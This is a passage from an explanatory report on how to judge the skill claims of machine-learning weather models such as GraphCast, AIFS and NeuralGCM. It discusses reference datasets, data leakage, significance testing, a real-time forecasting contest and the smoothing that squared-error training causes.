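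Masiwal and colleagues, in overlapping work by the same group, had found that NeuralGCM's 15-day onset forecasts were skilful against ordinary climatology. The baseline explains only part of the difference between the two studies' results, because they also used different grid cells and slightly different definitions of onset. But a reader who saw only the Masiwal result would have thought much better of the raw model.

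Aitken and colleagues argue that nobody should send out a forecast that cannot beat the evolving-expectations baseline, because some farmers take forecasts at face value. If a forecast is worse than what these farmers would have expected without it, they replace a better belief with a worse one and may plant based on it.

Requiring a forecast to beat the baseline on its own seems the right default, because a ministry that writes to millions of people can't know who will take the message literally, and the baseline takes almost no computing. The same rule applies to the first frost or the first hurricane of a season. It can, however, reject forecasts that would help farmers. Farmers who combine a forecast with their own knowledge can gain from it as long as it contains something new, even if it loses to the baseline on its own. Aitken and colleagues accept this, and they used the learned forecasts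 as one ingredient of the blended forecast. The baseline is also calculated from rainfall records, not from a survey of what farmers expect, so a forecast that fails the test could still help farmers whose own expectations are vaguer than the baseline.

### GraphCast's 1,380 targets

Physics-based forecasts are the usual baseline in claims about global models. The Innovation Commission's figure of 90% of 1,380 measures comes from *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), published in *Science* in 2023. Newer models have since outperformed GraphCast, but suppliers still make claims in this form.

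Each "target" was one variable at one height and one lead time, with the error averaged over the globe and the test year, 2018. Five variables (temperature, humidity, two components of wind and the height of pressure surfaces) at 13 levels, plus four surface variables, make 69 combinations. With 20 lead times, from 12 hours to 10 days, there are 1,380 targets. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3% of them. Lam and colleagues took the variables and levels from ECMWF's scorecard and an existing benchmark, so they did not pick the list to suit their model.

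A count of wins still has weaknesses. It gives a tiny win the same weight as a large one. The targets also overlap heavily, since a model that predicts temperature well at five days will probably do so at five and a half. The percentage also depends on which targets are included. Most of GraphCast's losses were in the stratosphere, far above the weather that people experience. Without the highest level, its wins were statistically significant on 96.9% of the remaining targets, and without the top two levels, on 99.7%. The headline percentage therefore understated the model's skill in this case, but a different choice of targets could just as easily have overstated it.

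Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution deterministic forecast, but not with ECMWF's ensemble, which they describe as especially important at ten days and beyond. ECMWF keeps upgrading its model, so a skill claim should include the version of the model used for comparison.

The 90% figure is almost no help with a decision about rain. GraphCast predicts rain, but Lam and colleagues left it out of the 1,380 targets because of known biases in ERA5's rainfall. The targets also extend only ten days ahead, and a global average is little guide to skill in one district. Later tests of these uses gave mixed results, which nobody could have predicted from the 90% figure. In Masiwal and colleagues' monsoon benchmark, GraphCast was the only model whose date errors and false-alarm rate were worse than climatology's in every test period. Over Africa, after calibration,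 GraphCast's rain forecasts beat ECMWF's in most wet areas.

### Which record to treat as the truth

Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5, and they scored HRES against ECMWF's analyses. Other testers use satellite estimates or ground instruments. Each of these references has its own errors.

| Reference | How it is made | Main weakness as the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis, such as ERA5 | One fixed physics-based model and assimilation system, run over the archive of past observations | Leans on the model where observations are few; its rain is largely model output |
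| A forecasting centre's own analysis | The same process in real time, with the current model | Shares errors with the forecasts of the centre that made it |
| Satellite rain estimates | Infrared and microwave measurements converted into rain, usually adjusted to gauges | The conversion fails in some terrain and climates; products disagree |
| Stations and rain gauges | Direct measurement at a point | Sparse; can under-catch rain; a point differs from a grid-cell average |

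ERA5 remains the usual reference. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) describes it as commonly used to evaluate such models and scores every forecast against it. This does little harm in that study, which compares each model with a copy of itself that needs less computing power, using the same reference for both. The choice of reference matters much more when a tester compares a learned model with a physics-based one, or when the forecast is of rain.

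Measurements of temperature, wind and pressure keep ERA5 close to reality for those variables. But ERA5 does not directly assimilate rainfall measurements, and its rain comes from the forecast model inside the reanalysis, as *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!* (2025) explains. *Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations* (2026) attributes ERA5's rain biases to this lack of direct assimilation and to the model's approximate formulas for clouds and storms. The largest errors are in the tropics and move north and south through the year with the tropical rain belt, which covers many of the countries that most need better rain forecasts.

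For rain, ERA5 is closer to a short forecast than to an observation, so a good score against it shows that a learned model can reproduce another model's rain. Cooper and colleagues found that ERA5 approximates satellite-measured rain poorly in the tropics, and that the learned models trained on it also performed poorly there before correction. Some developers have responded by changing the training data. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) describes a model trained on satellite observations, and the version of NeuralGCM used for India's forecasts was also trained on rainfall from a satellite product.

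### Scoring a model on the data it learned from

If ERA5 is a degree too cold over a plain, a model trained on it will tend to be too cold there as well. In a test against ERA5, that model's forecast is scored as correct, while a physics-based forecast that got the real temperature right is scored as a degree too warm.

Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, measured the effect over India. They ran seven learned models for 2022 and compared the same forecasts of surface temperature and wind with ERA5, with ECMWF's high-resolution data and with 458 weather stations. Errors were 15–45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. (They also report roughly a factor of two for 15-day forecasts, so the range can't include the longest lead times.)

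Part of that gap would appear for any model, because a station doesn't measure what a grid cell represents. The pattern across models is better evidence that the training data matter. Most of the models had their smallest errors against ERA5, which supplied most or all of their training data. Microsoft's Aurora, trained on sixteen datasets, was closest to ECMWF's high-resolution data. GraphCast, which Google had fine-tuned on ECMWF's high-resolution data, was closest to ERA5 for the first day and to the high-resolution data after that.

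Gupta and colleagues compared day-ahead rain forecasts from three models with India's rain gauges in the 2022 and 2024 monsoons. National totals agreed well, but the forecasts followed ERA5's rain more closely than the gauge readings, even though ERA5 takes in no rainfall measurements from India. All three models predicted too much light rain and too few days with more than 50 mm. ERA5's distribution of rain was similar to the models', so a test against ERA5 would have largely hidden the shortage of heavy rain, the part that matters for floods.

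The models forecast slightly more rain overall than the gauges recorded. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the gauges are part of the reason, because they lose rain to wind and splashing and are too sparse in places, but the study did not settle the question. The test also produced no clear winner, since GraphCast had lower errors than AIFS at most lead times in 2022, while AIFS did better at longer lead times in 2024.

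The choice of reference data can also change which kind of model scores best. Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026), in *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, compared wind forecasts up to three days ahead from GraphCast, NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and HRES for 2016–2022. Both learned models beat HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest typical error when measured against 12 weather stations, at 2.89 metres per second compared with 2.94 for GraphCast and 2.96 for FourCastNet 3.

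These differences are tiny, and only the one between HRES and FourCastNet 3 was statistically significant. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the learned models started from ERA5, which no live forecast can do, while Chen and colleagues used a coarsened version of HRES and a single member of FourCastNet 3's ensemble. The learned models clearly beat HRES only when scored against the data they had learned from, but these results do not establish that physics-based wind forecasts are better in Norway.

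*Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) argues that testers should score each model against the dataset it was trained on, and that the choice of dataset makes a significant difference only at early lead times. Lam and colleagues used two references for a similar reason. HRES starts from a different estimate of the atmosphere than ERA5, so scoring it against ERA5 would have given it an error before the forecast began. That would be unfair in a comparison of how well each model predicts changes in the weather from its own starting point.

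The argument is reasonable for researchers comparing methods, and for the large-scale flow, where ERA5 and the analyses are close. It doesn't help someone who needs to know how much rain will fall. Over India, the gap between errors measured against stations and errors measured against ERA5 grew with lead time. There is also no reason to expect a bias in the training rainfall data to fade after the first few days, since the model reproduces it at every step.

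Repeating the test with a second reference is an easy but partial remedy. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses both ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, while noting that both only approximate the true state of the atmosphere. Both were produced with ECMWF's models, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with instruments. For this reason, Bröcker and colleagues want benchmarks to include real observations, though they warn that interpreting station data takes expertise that many model developers lack.

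### A grid cell and a field

Station tests have their own difficulty because a typical learned model predicts one amount of rain for a whole grid cell, whereas a gauge measures only the rain that falls into its funnel. The cells are about 28 km across at the equator.

Suppose a storm drops 60 mm of rain on a tenth of a grid cell, flooding the farms there, and leaves the rest dry. The average over the cell is 6 mm, so a forecast of 6 mm is exactly right for the cell but wrong for every farm in it. Compared with a single rain gauge, the forecast would be off by 54 mm if the gauge were in the wet part and by 6 mm if it were in the dry part. The forecast tells farmers to expect rain in the area, but not how much will fall on their own crops.

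An error measured at a station combines the forecast's error for the grid cell with the difference between the cell and the station. *Performance Evaluation of the WeatherEx Forecasting System (WFS) for Extreme Monsoon Rainfall* (2026), which tested 108 pairs of station readings and forecasts from one rain event in Kerala, notes that this difference matters even for a model with kilometre-sized cells, especially on steep ground.

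In Norway, errors depended far more on the place than on the model. Overall, the best and worst models differed by only 0.07 metres per second. All three had errors below 1.8 at Bardufoss, in a sheltered valley, but between 4.6 and 5.2 at Fakken, on a coastal ridge where the terrain channels the wind. A buyer who tested only at Bardufoss would think well of all three. Chen and colleagues suspect that the low error there is partly luck, because the models may treat the area as rough mountain that slows the wind, when the valley's shelter actually causes the calm.

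Onset forecasts for India cover much larger areas. Masiwal and colleagues checked forecasts against rain-gauge readings averaged over cells of 4° by 4°, more than 400 km across. Aitken and colleagues used 2° cells, about 220 km across, and accounted for the variation of onset dates within each cell when deciding which cells should receive forecasts. Their skill figures apply to the average rain over areas of these sizes. The rains can reach one end of such a cell well before the other, so a farmer who reads the forecast as a promise about one village is relying on accuracy that no one has tested.

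A tester can see how much of a station error comes from the grid by comparing the gridded reference with the stations before testing the forecasts. If ERA5's wind at a station is off by 2 metres per second on average, a model trained to reproduce ERA5 is unlikely to do better there without local correction. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison alongside their main test.

### Satellite rain where gauges are few

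Much of Africa has too few rain gauges for a test like the one in India, and the number is falling. Testers there mostly rely on rainfall estimates that combine satellite measurements with readings from the available gauges.

Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, ran the broadest recent test of this kind. They compared rain forecasts from three Google models (GraphCast, GenCast and FGN) with ECMWF's ensemble across the continent, using data from 2020 to 2025 and lead times of one to nine days. They applied the same statistical correction to every model, fitting it on some years and testing it on others. They repeated the test with three rain products: NASA's IMERG, NOAA's RFEv2, and CHIRPS, which is widely used to monitor drought.

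For the continent as a whole, the results depended on which rainfall product was used as the truth. With IMERG, the learned models were clearly better than ECMWF's. With RFEv2, there was no significant difference between them. With CHIRPS, every model except GraphCast was worse than climatology.

Most of the disagreement came from dry areas. CHIRPS records exactly zero rain wherever the long-term average for the period is zero. GraphCast, which makes a single forecast, predicts no rain more often than an ensemble does, so it matches CHIRPS there. Nath and colleagues suspect that its advantage in those areas is largely an artefact. They add that models also tend to produce too much very light rain, and that only station data could distinguish between the two explanations.

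In areas with meaningful rainfall, the learned models did better against all three products, though the margin was about half as large with RFEv2 and CHIRPS as with IMERG. Above 2,000 metres the advantage largely disappeared, probably because ECMWF's finer grid represents mountains better. Measured against IMERG, gains were typically 7–10% in eastern and southern Africa outside the main June–September season, and 3–5% in the Congo Basin.

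Nath and colleagues report a median improvement of about 5% over ECMWF's ensemble, counting only the grid cells where the difference was statistically significant. Including the other cells would probably lower the figure, since small differences are the most likely to fail the significance test. The gain is real but modest, and far smaller than a reader might expect from a model that beats the ensemble on 90% of targets.

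Correcting forecasts towards a satellite product brings back the problem of testing a model on its own training data. Cooper and colleagues fitted their corrections to IMERG and then scored the results against IMERG, though for different years. Some of the improvement over the raw forecast may therefore come from learning IMERG's mistakes. They found that IMERG shows suspicious local increases in rain over the swamps of South Sudan and Tanzania, which other reports do not support. In part of South Sudan, the correction appears to have reproduced this pattern, which makes the forecast worse even though it improves the score against IMERG.

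Nath and colleagues reduce this risk by using three products, but they also fit a separate correction to each one. Neither study tests the forecasts directly against individual gauges. Cooper and colleagues report that East Africa has rain gauges that IMERG leaves out, and they suggest using them to improve the satellite data. Holding some of these gauges back to test the forecasts would be worthwhile, because neither the corrected forecasts nor the satellite product would have been fitted to them.

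## Testing on weather the model has not seen

Testers need to keep some years out of the training data, as well as some rain gauges. If a model was trained on data from June 2015, a good hindcast for that month is weak evidence of how well it will forecast next June.

Out-of-sample testing means scoring a model only on weather that was not used to build it. Data leakage happens when information about the test period gets into the model, its settings or its starting conditions. Leakage usually makes a model look better in testing than it will be in use, and it cannot be detected from the score alone.

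### How test data leak in

The simplest leak is an overlap between training years and test years. *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025) describes an archive of GraphCast forecasts for 1979–2024. Google trained GraphCast on ERA5 for 1979–2017, so at least 39 of the archive's 46 years are training years. Skill computed from the whole archive therefore mostly measures how well GraphCast fits data it has already seen. If errors are smaller in the training years than in live use, a post-processing correction fitted to those years will also underestimate the uncertainty of live forecasts.

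Fine-tuning on recent years is easier to miss, because a model's description may give only the main training period. Masiwal and colleagues list the years behind each model in their Indian monsoon benchmark, which used 2019–2024 as its recent test period:

| Model | Training years | Clean seasons in the 2019–2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (37 levels) | 1979–2017 | 6 |
| GenCast | 1979–2018 | 6 |
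| NeuralGCM (version used for India) | 2001–2018 | 6 |
| FuXi-S2S | 1950–2016 | 3 (public hindcasts end in 2021) |
| AIFS Single, version 1.0 | 1979–2022, with fine-tuning on 2016–2022 | 2 |

AIFS was one of the two models chosen for India's forecasts, and only the 2023 and 2024 seasons were available for testing it on weather outside its training data. The 2025 and 2026 seasons have since added two more, but ECMWF has also replaced version 1.0 of the model. Each retraining on newer data leaves fewer such seasons for testing.

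Specialists can disagree about which years a model was trained on. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) checks for over-fitting by testing the fine-tuned model on 2017 and the end of 2023, which are outside the fine-tuning years. It treats 2017 as falling after GraphCast's main training period, but Masiwal and colleagues include 2017 in that period. If they are right, the original model had already been trained on one of the two test periods.

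In the monsoon benchmark, results were similar for periods that included training years and periods that did not, except for FuXi-S2S. Its 15-day probability forecasts were worse than climatology in the three seasons outside its training data, and did better over 2004–2021, most of which it had trained on. Masiwal and colleagues suggest that the poor result may come from the small sample or from ensemble members that are too similar. Leakage could also explain the difference, but three seasons are too few to tell. The models are not trained to predict onset dates, which probably limits how much they gain from training on a particular monsoon.

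A third leak comes from choosing a model, or its settings, by its test results. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions, and the skill measured for each has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will look about 9 points better than it is, just by luck. In practice the errors are correlated, which usually makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

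The remedy is to use separate years for training, design choices and testing. In *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adjusts a model's starting conditions. They trained its main component on data from 2020 and used 2021 to choose the design, then retrained on both years. They kept 2022 for an independent check of that component and 2023 for the final forecast test.

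Public benchmarks make it harder to keep test data independent of model development. When many developers see scores for the same test year and keep whatever improves them, they collectively tune their models to that year, even if nobody trains on it. Bröcker and colleagues warn that standard test data, though they make comparisons fairer, can encourage this kind of over-fitting. They have no settled solution.

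### One onset a year

A forecast of tomorrow's temperature can be tested hundreds of times a year, but each place has only one monsoon onset a year. A model trained on data through 2018 can therefore be tested on only six onsets it has not seen at each place, those from 2019 to 2024. If it predicts five of the six correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run success rate runs from 36% to nearly 100%.

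Counting more places does not add an independent test for each one, because a stalled monsoon delays the rain in many places at once. About ten of the benchmark's grid cells cover India's core monsoon zone, which gives about 60 cases over six seasons but far fewer independent tests.

Masiwal and colleagues also tested on 1965–1978, before most of the models' training data begin. For a model trained on 1979–2018, this raises the number of unseen seasons from 6 to 20. They could do this because India's rain-gauge records go back to 1901. The added years are not unseen for FuXi-S2S, whose training data start in 1950. The version of NeuralGCM used for India was trained only on 2001–2018, so it can also be tested on 1979–2000.

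A hindcast for 1970 starts from a poorer estimate of the atmosphere than a forecast would today, because ERA5 has far fewer observations from before the satellite era, especially over the oceans. This should make the model look worse than it is. But the climatological baseline was also less accurate in those years, as described earlier, which makes the model look better. The two effects may not cancel, so a tester should report the early and recent years separately before pooling them.

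Developers can also hold back years from the middle of the record. ECMWF withheld 2007–2011 when training AIFS-SUBS, a learned model for forecasts two to six weeks ahead. It chose those years because they had good satellite coverage, an El Niño, a strong La Niña and several sudden warmings of the stratosphere, which affect the weather below for weeks (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*). Five years is short for this field, where about twenty is usual, but the model cannot train on any year that is held back. The split is also imperfect because the model trained on years both before and after the gap, so it may have picked up information about the climate of 2007–2011 that no forecaster had in 2006.

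A test on years the model has not seen can still mislead if the hindcasts start only just before known events. Suppose a useless model always predicts monsoon onset ten days after the forecast starts. A tester who starts one hindcast ten days before each actual onset will find no error. If the hindcasts started twice a week from the beginning of May, the same model would give repeated false alarms during weeks of dry weather. Masiwal and colleagues used this schedule each year so that such false alarms would show up. Case studies of famous storms also miss false alarms, because they leave out the storms that a model predicted but that never formed.

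### Starting conditions that nobody had at the time

Hindcasts usually start from ERA5, whose estimate for a given hour also uses observations made later. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a widely used benchmark, explains that ERA5 combines observations in 12-hour windows, from 21:00 to 09:00 UTC and from 09:00 to 21:00. ERA5's estimate for midnight therefore uses observations from up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for an operational analysis. A six-hour forecast from midnight can start from observations of the weather it is supposed to predict.

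Lam and colleagues limited this advantage by starting GraphCast at 06:00 and 18:00, when ERA5 uses observations from only three hours ahead, like the analysis behind ECMWF's forecasts. They found that extra look-ahead visibly improved GraphCast's forecasts and that the improvement persisted at longer lead times. WeatherBench 2 puts the difference in GraphCast's error at up to 5%. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) calls the effect small, particularly at long lead times, and mostly ignores it. The imbalance can also favour physics-based models. In the tests in *GenCast* (2023), ECMWF's ensemble had up to two hours more look-ahead than the learned models.

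A few hours of look-ahead matter when a claim rests on a margin of a few percent in forecasts one or two days ahead, but much less for monsoon onset. Masiwal and colleagues started their hindcasts at midnight, when the look-ahead is longest, but nine hours is small compared with errors of several days in the onset date.

The larger problem is that live forecasts have to start from a real-time analysis, because even the preliminary version of ERA5 runs about five days behind real time. Running the same model from both ERA5 and the real-time analysis shows how much forecast skill is lost.

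Seo and colleagues tested Aurora, FengWu, GraphCast, AIFS and an ensemble model, FourCastNet 3, on forecasts up to ten days ahead from 24 start dates in 2023. Forecasts started from the US weather service's analysis generally had larger errors than those started from ERA5. For FourCastNet 3, the gap was widest in the first days and then narrowed.

*HealDA* (2026) measures the loss in hours of lead time. It ran FourCastNet 3 on 128 start dates in 2022, both from ERA5 and from an analysis that a learned system had produced from observations. Forecasts from the learned system's analysis lost up to 12–18 hours, so at worst a three-day forecast was roughly as accurate as one of three and a half days or a little more from ERA5. The loss stayed roughly constant as the forecast went on, which fits with the narrowing gap that Seo and colleagues found, because half a day makes a smaller proportional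 difference once errors have grown large.

Both tests probably overstate the loss, because they also scored the forecasts against ERA5, which disadvantages forecasts started from any other analysis. Scoring the forecasts against weather station observations would show how much of the loss a user would notice.

The loss comes largely from the mismatch between the starting data and the training data, and starting from ERA5 is not always better. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS-SUBS on its own operational analyses. When Schloer and colleagues started it from ERA5 instead, it scored slightly below a sister model trained only on ERA5, which they attribute to the change in starting data. In the opposite case, the errors of ECMWF's older AIFS rose after the analysis changed, as described earlier.

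The usual fix is to fine-tune the model on the real-time analysis, but results are mixed. Fine-tuning significantly reduced GraphCast's errors in the height of pressure surfaces when the model started from Canadian analyses. But *CSU-PCAST* (2025), which presents a model for heavy rain, reports that fine-tuning on US analyses made the forecasts slightly worse, perhaps because the model learned some of the analyses' errors. Seo and colleagues instead adjust the model's starting state to fit observations, which recovered much of the lost accuracy. However, their main test used observations from around six hours after the start time. They say it was not meant as a comparison under real-time conditions, so a buyer should not assume the same gain in a live service.

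A tester can avoid the problem by starting every model from archived real-time analyses, as Wessel and colleagues did when they compared temperature forecasts.

### Could the difference be chance?

Suppose model A has a lower average error than model B over a test year. Before calling A better, a checker needs to know how easily the result could have come out the other way.

Forecast errors on neighbouring days are related. A model that misses a heatwave on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday too, so 365 daily forecasts contain much less information than 365 independent ones. A block bootstrap allows for this. The tester draws blocks of consecutive days at random from the test period, with repeats allowed, until they add up to the original length, and then computes the model's skill on those days. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 90% of the results form a 90% interval for the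 model's skill. The blocks have to be long enough that errors in one are nearly unrelated to errors in the next. For monsoon onset, each block should be a whole season.

The Diebold–Mariano test asks whether two forecasts are equally accurate. For each date $t$, the tester takes the difference between their scores, $d_t = S_{A,t} - S_{B,t}$, and computes

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\hat{V}(\bar{d})}}$$

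Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, and $\hat{V}(\bar{d})$ is its estimated variance, including the correlation between nearby dates. Both models tend to do worse on the same days, and taking differences cancels that shared difficulty. If the forecasts were equally good, the statistic would fall beyond about ±1.96 only 5% of the time in a large sample. With six onsets, that threshold is unreliable because it rests on a large-sample approximation.

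Running many tests creates another problem. Among 420 comparisons at the 5% level, about 21 will look significant by chance even if no model is better than any other. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

It then accepts only the first $k$ results, which keeps the expected share of false findings among them to about 5%. Maps need this kind of correction as much as tables do. If a map marks every grid cell where a difference is significant at the 90% level, it will mark about a tenth of the cells even when there is no difference anywhere.

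Wessel and colleagues used all three methods. WeatherNext 2's 25% advantage over ECMWF's raw ensemble has a 90% interval of 24–25%. For extreme heat, they made 420 comparisons with the raw ensemble across models, scores, thresholds and lead times, and all remained significant after correction. Chance within the test year does not plausibly explain the extreme-heat results.

But all the forecasts were for 2022. Resampling the days of 2022 can't produce a year with a strong El Niño or a different pattern of heatwaves, so the narrow interval shows how well the study measured the advantage in 2022, and is a much weaker guide to how far it varies from year to year. Bröcker and colleagues consider evaluations of one or a few years weak evidence because important patterns in the atmosphere change over longer periods. They also point out that a seller can choose the period in which a forecast did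 best.

They recommend bootstrapping or cross-validation over several years. In cross-validation, the developer leaves out one block of years, trains on the rest, tests on the missing block and repeats this for each block. Training the model this many times takes little computing for a statistical correction but a lot for a global model, though it may be more feasible than it sounds. The first training stage of AIFS-SUBS took about four days on 16 graphics processors. Leaving out nine five-year blocks in turn would take around five weeks on the same hardware, plus time for fine-tuning.

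### Forecasts lodged before the event

The surest protection against leakage is to have someone else receive and store the forecast before the weather happens, because then it can't contain the outcome, whatever its developer did. This also tests things that a hindcast skips, such as whether the data arrive on time. The drawback is that collecting twenty seasons of live onset forecasts takes twenty years, while hindcasts for the same number of seasons may take days to compute.

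A hindcast for the period of a past contest is not equivalent to an entry in that contest. *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting in the Western U.S. with Machine Learning* (2018) reports that its method beat the top competitor in an earlier contest, the Rodeo, on all four tasks over 26 forecast dates. The paper notes that the competitors' scores came from real-time systems that may have changed during the contest, whereas its own method was fixed and scored separately.

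ECMWF runs the AI Weather Quest, a real-time contest for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. It opened on 14 August 2025 after a five-month trial. Every week, teams submit global forecasts of average temperature and total rain over land, and of average sea-level pressure, for days 19–25 and 26–32. For each place, they give the probability that the value will fall in each of five ranges that were equally common over the previous 20 years. A forecast of 20% for each range is climatology and scores 0.

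ECMWF's *Evaluation System* sets out the other rules. To be ranked for a 13-week period, a team must submit forecasts from the same model every week, so it cannot switch models after poor results. ECMWF scores the forecasts against the preliminary version of ERA5 and publishes both the forecasts and the scoring code. This openness matters because ECMWF also enters its own models, and one of the contest's organisers is a co-author of the winning team's paper.

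The qualifying rule excluded most models from the full ranking. Loegel, Talib and colleagues report in *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* that 13 of 60 models qualified in the first period (September to November 2025) and 18 of 66 in the second (December to February).

Beating climatology this far ahead was hard. In *The AI Weather Quest*, Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report that five models did so at both lead times in the first period and seven in the second. MicroDuet, from a team led by Microsoft, came first in both periods. It post-processes ECMWF's physics-based forecasts to correct them, and it significantly outperformed the uncorrected forecasts for every variable and lead time. The best purely learned model and the best hybrid showed few significant gains over ECMWF's physics-based model, except for rain.

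Even the winner's margins were small. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026), the paper on MicroDuet, reports scores of 0.06–0.07 for rain in the first period, or 6–7% less error than climatology. The rain forecasts of all six physics-based weather centres in the comparison were worse than climatology, even after correction.

MicroDuet also shows that careful hindcasts can predict live performance. For their hindcasts of 2016–2024, Guan and colleagues retrained the correction for every forecast date, using only data available that day. The corrected forecasts scored roughly three times the raw ECMWF ensemble's 0.023 for rain, about the level MicroDuet later reached in the contest. The comparison is not exact because the live entry combined two corrected forecasts.

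FuXi-S2S did less well. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which it outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Schloer and colleagues found that, over 29 weeks of the contest, its average score across the three variables was significantly lower than that of their own ERA5-trained model, which roughly tied with ECMWF's physics-based model. FuXi-S2S still had the highest rain scores of the three models. The earlier tests covered other years, so the difference in results doesn't prove leakage, but a buyer who had relied on the hindcast claim would have expected better scores.

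Later results also need careful reading. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* page lists CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers for March to May 2026, but not MicroDuet's team. By the end of the first year, ECMWF reported that more than 45 teams had taken part and that more models were beating climatology. After one of the contest's advisers asked for a check, ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) reported that most of the increase came from new entrants, while the number of skilful models among regular participants stayed fairly stable. Talib and colleagues had read the early rise as a sign that teams were improving their systems. Some of the best weeks also fell during the current El Niño–La Niña event and recent heatwaves, so a model that enters in a predictable season can look better than one that has competed all year.

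The contest rules out the most common leaks but has other limits for a ministry. The rankings so far are based on global averages of weekly weather, and the official rain score uses ERA5, which has the biases described earlier. ECMWF also compares the forecasts with other rainfall datasets, but these results don't affect the rankings. It plans to add regional scores in the second year.

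## What accuracy scores reward, and when stated probabilities can be trusted

A model can score well on weather outside its training data and still lead to poor decisions, because every score favours some kinds of forecast over others. Most of the early learned models were trained to minimise squared error, which favours forecasts close to the average of the possible outcomes. That average can be a poor guide to whether a village will flood or a field will be wet enough to sow.

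### Why squared error favours the average

Suppose 20 mm of rain will fall tomorrow at either A or B, with equal chance, and none at the other. A forecast of 10 mm at both is wrong by 10 mm at each, so its mean squared error is 100. A forecast of 20 mm at A and none at B is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 mm at both places the other half, when its mean squared error is 400, so its average is 200.

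The 10 mm forecast has the best score, although it describes something that cannot happen. If the weather service issues warnings only when the forecast exceeds 15 mm, this forecast never triggers one. The forecast that picks A leads to a warning in the right place half the time, but it scores 200, the same as a forecast of no rain anywhere.

A forecast that puts a real storm in the wrong place loses points twice, once for missing the storm where it hit and once for predicting it where it didn't. Meteorologists call this the double penalty (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025, *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*).

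The same thing happens with any uncertain outcome $Y$ and any single forecast $x$:

$$E[(x - Y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (x - E[Y])^2$$

The first term on the right is the variance of the outcome, which no forecast can change. The second is zero only when $x$ equals the mean of the possible outcomes, so a model trained on squared error learns to predict that mean. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median. If a place has a 40% chance of 20 mm of rain and a 60% chance of staying dry, the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is no rain.

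Flood warnings can fail because the average stays below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10 mm doesn't solve this, because a forecast of 10 mm could mean 10 mm everywhere or an even chance of 20 mm and nothing. Farmers who need 15 mm to plant would wait at both A and B, although one of the two is about to get enough. If they sowed on a forecast of 10 mm instead, those at the dry place would lose their seed.

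### Smooth maps and weak storms

Subich and colleagues show how much a model can reduce its squared error by flattening its forecasts. If a forecast has a correlation of $\rho$ with the outcome, its squared error is lowest when its highs and lows are $\rho$ times as large as the real ones. With a correlation of 0.6 and a real variance of 1, a forecast with realistic highs and lows has a squared error of 0.80, and one that shrinks them to 60% has 0.64. The error falls by 20%, although the second forecast contains no new information about the weather.

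Accuracy scores penalize forecasts of small weather features most because these features are harder to place. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that the penalty for a 50 km position error is about 1,600 times larger for a cluster of thunderstorms than for a wave thousands of kilometres long. A model that can't place thunderstorms that precisely scores better if it leaves them out.

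GraphCast forecasts on a grid of about 28 km, but Subich and colleagues put its effective resolution at 1,250 km. Effective resolution is the smallest scale at which a model keeps most of the real variation. They changed the training loss to penalise wrong strength and wrong position separately. After the equivalent of 26 days of training on one graphics processor, the effective resolution was 160 km, and forecasts of cyclone strength and extreme surface winds had improved. A buyer who ranks models by squared error alone could easily prefer the original model, whose forecasts are blurrier.

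Smoothing does not explain all of the learned models' success. According to Subich and colleagues, Lam and colleagues also compared GraphCast with ECMWF's physics-based model after allowing for the best possible blurring, and GraphCast kept its advantage. A finer grid does not eliminate smoothing. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026), which presents a learned model with a 1 km grid over Switzerland, reports weakened peaks in rain and mountain wind and attributes them to training on squared error.

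### Physical consistency, then and now

Early tests also found faults in the physics of learned forecasts. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, examined Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa for Typhoon Doksuri (lower pressure means a stronger storm). ECMWF's physics-based model predicted 957 hPa, and the storm reached 944 hPa.

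Bonavita also checked geostrophic balance. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow nearly along lines of equal pressure, and faster where the lines are closer together. Real winds depart slightly from this balance, and the departures accompany the rising air that produces rain. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts, the departures were too small and shrank further with lead time. Vertical motion over the oceans was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts on a similar grid. These wind checks covered only a few days in September 2023. The published version, *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2024), extended the analysis to GraphCast and FourCastNet and was also critical.

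Researchers at LMU Munich found that small errors in the starting state grew far too slowly in an early learned model, so the model would overstate how predictable the weather is. An ensemble that relied on slightly different starting states would have had too little spread and understated the uncertainty.

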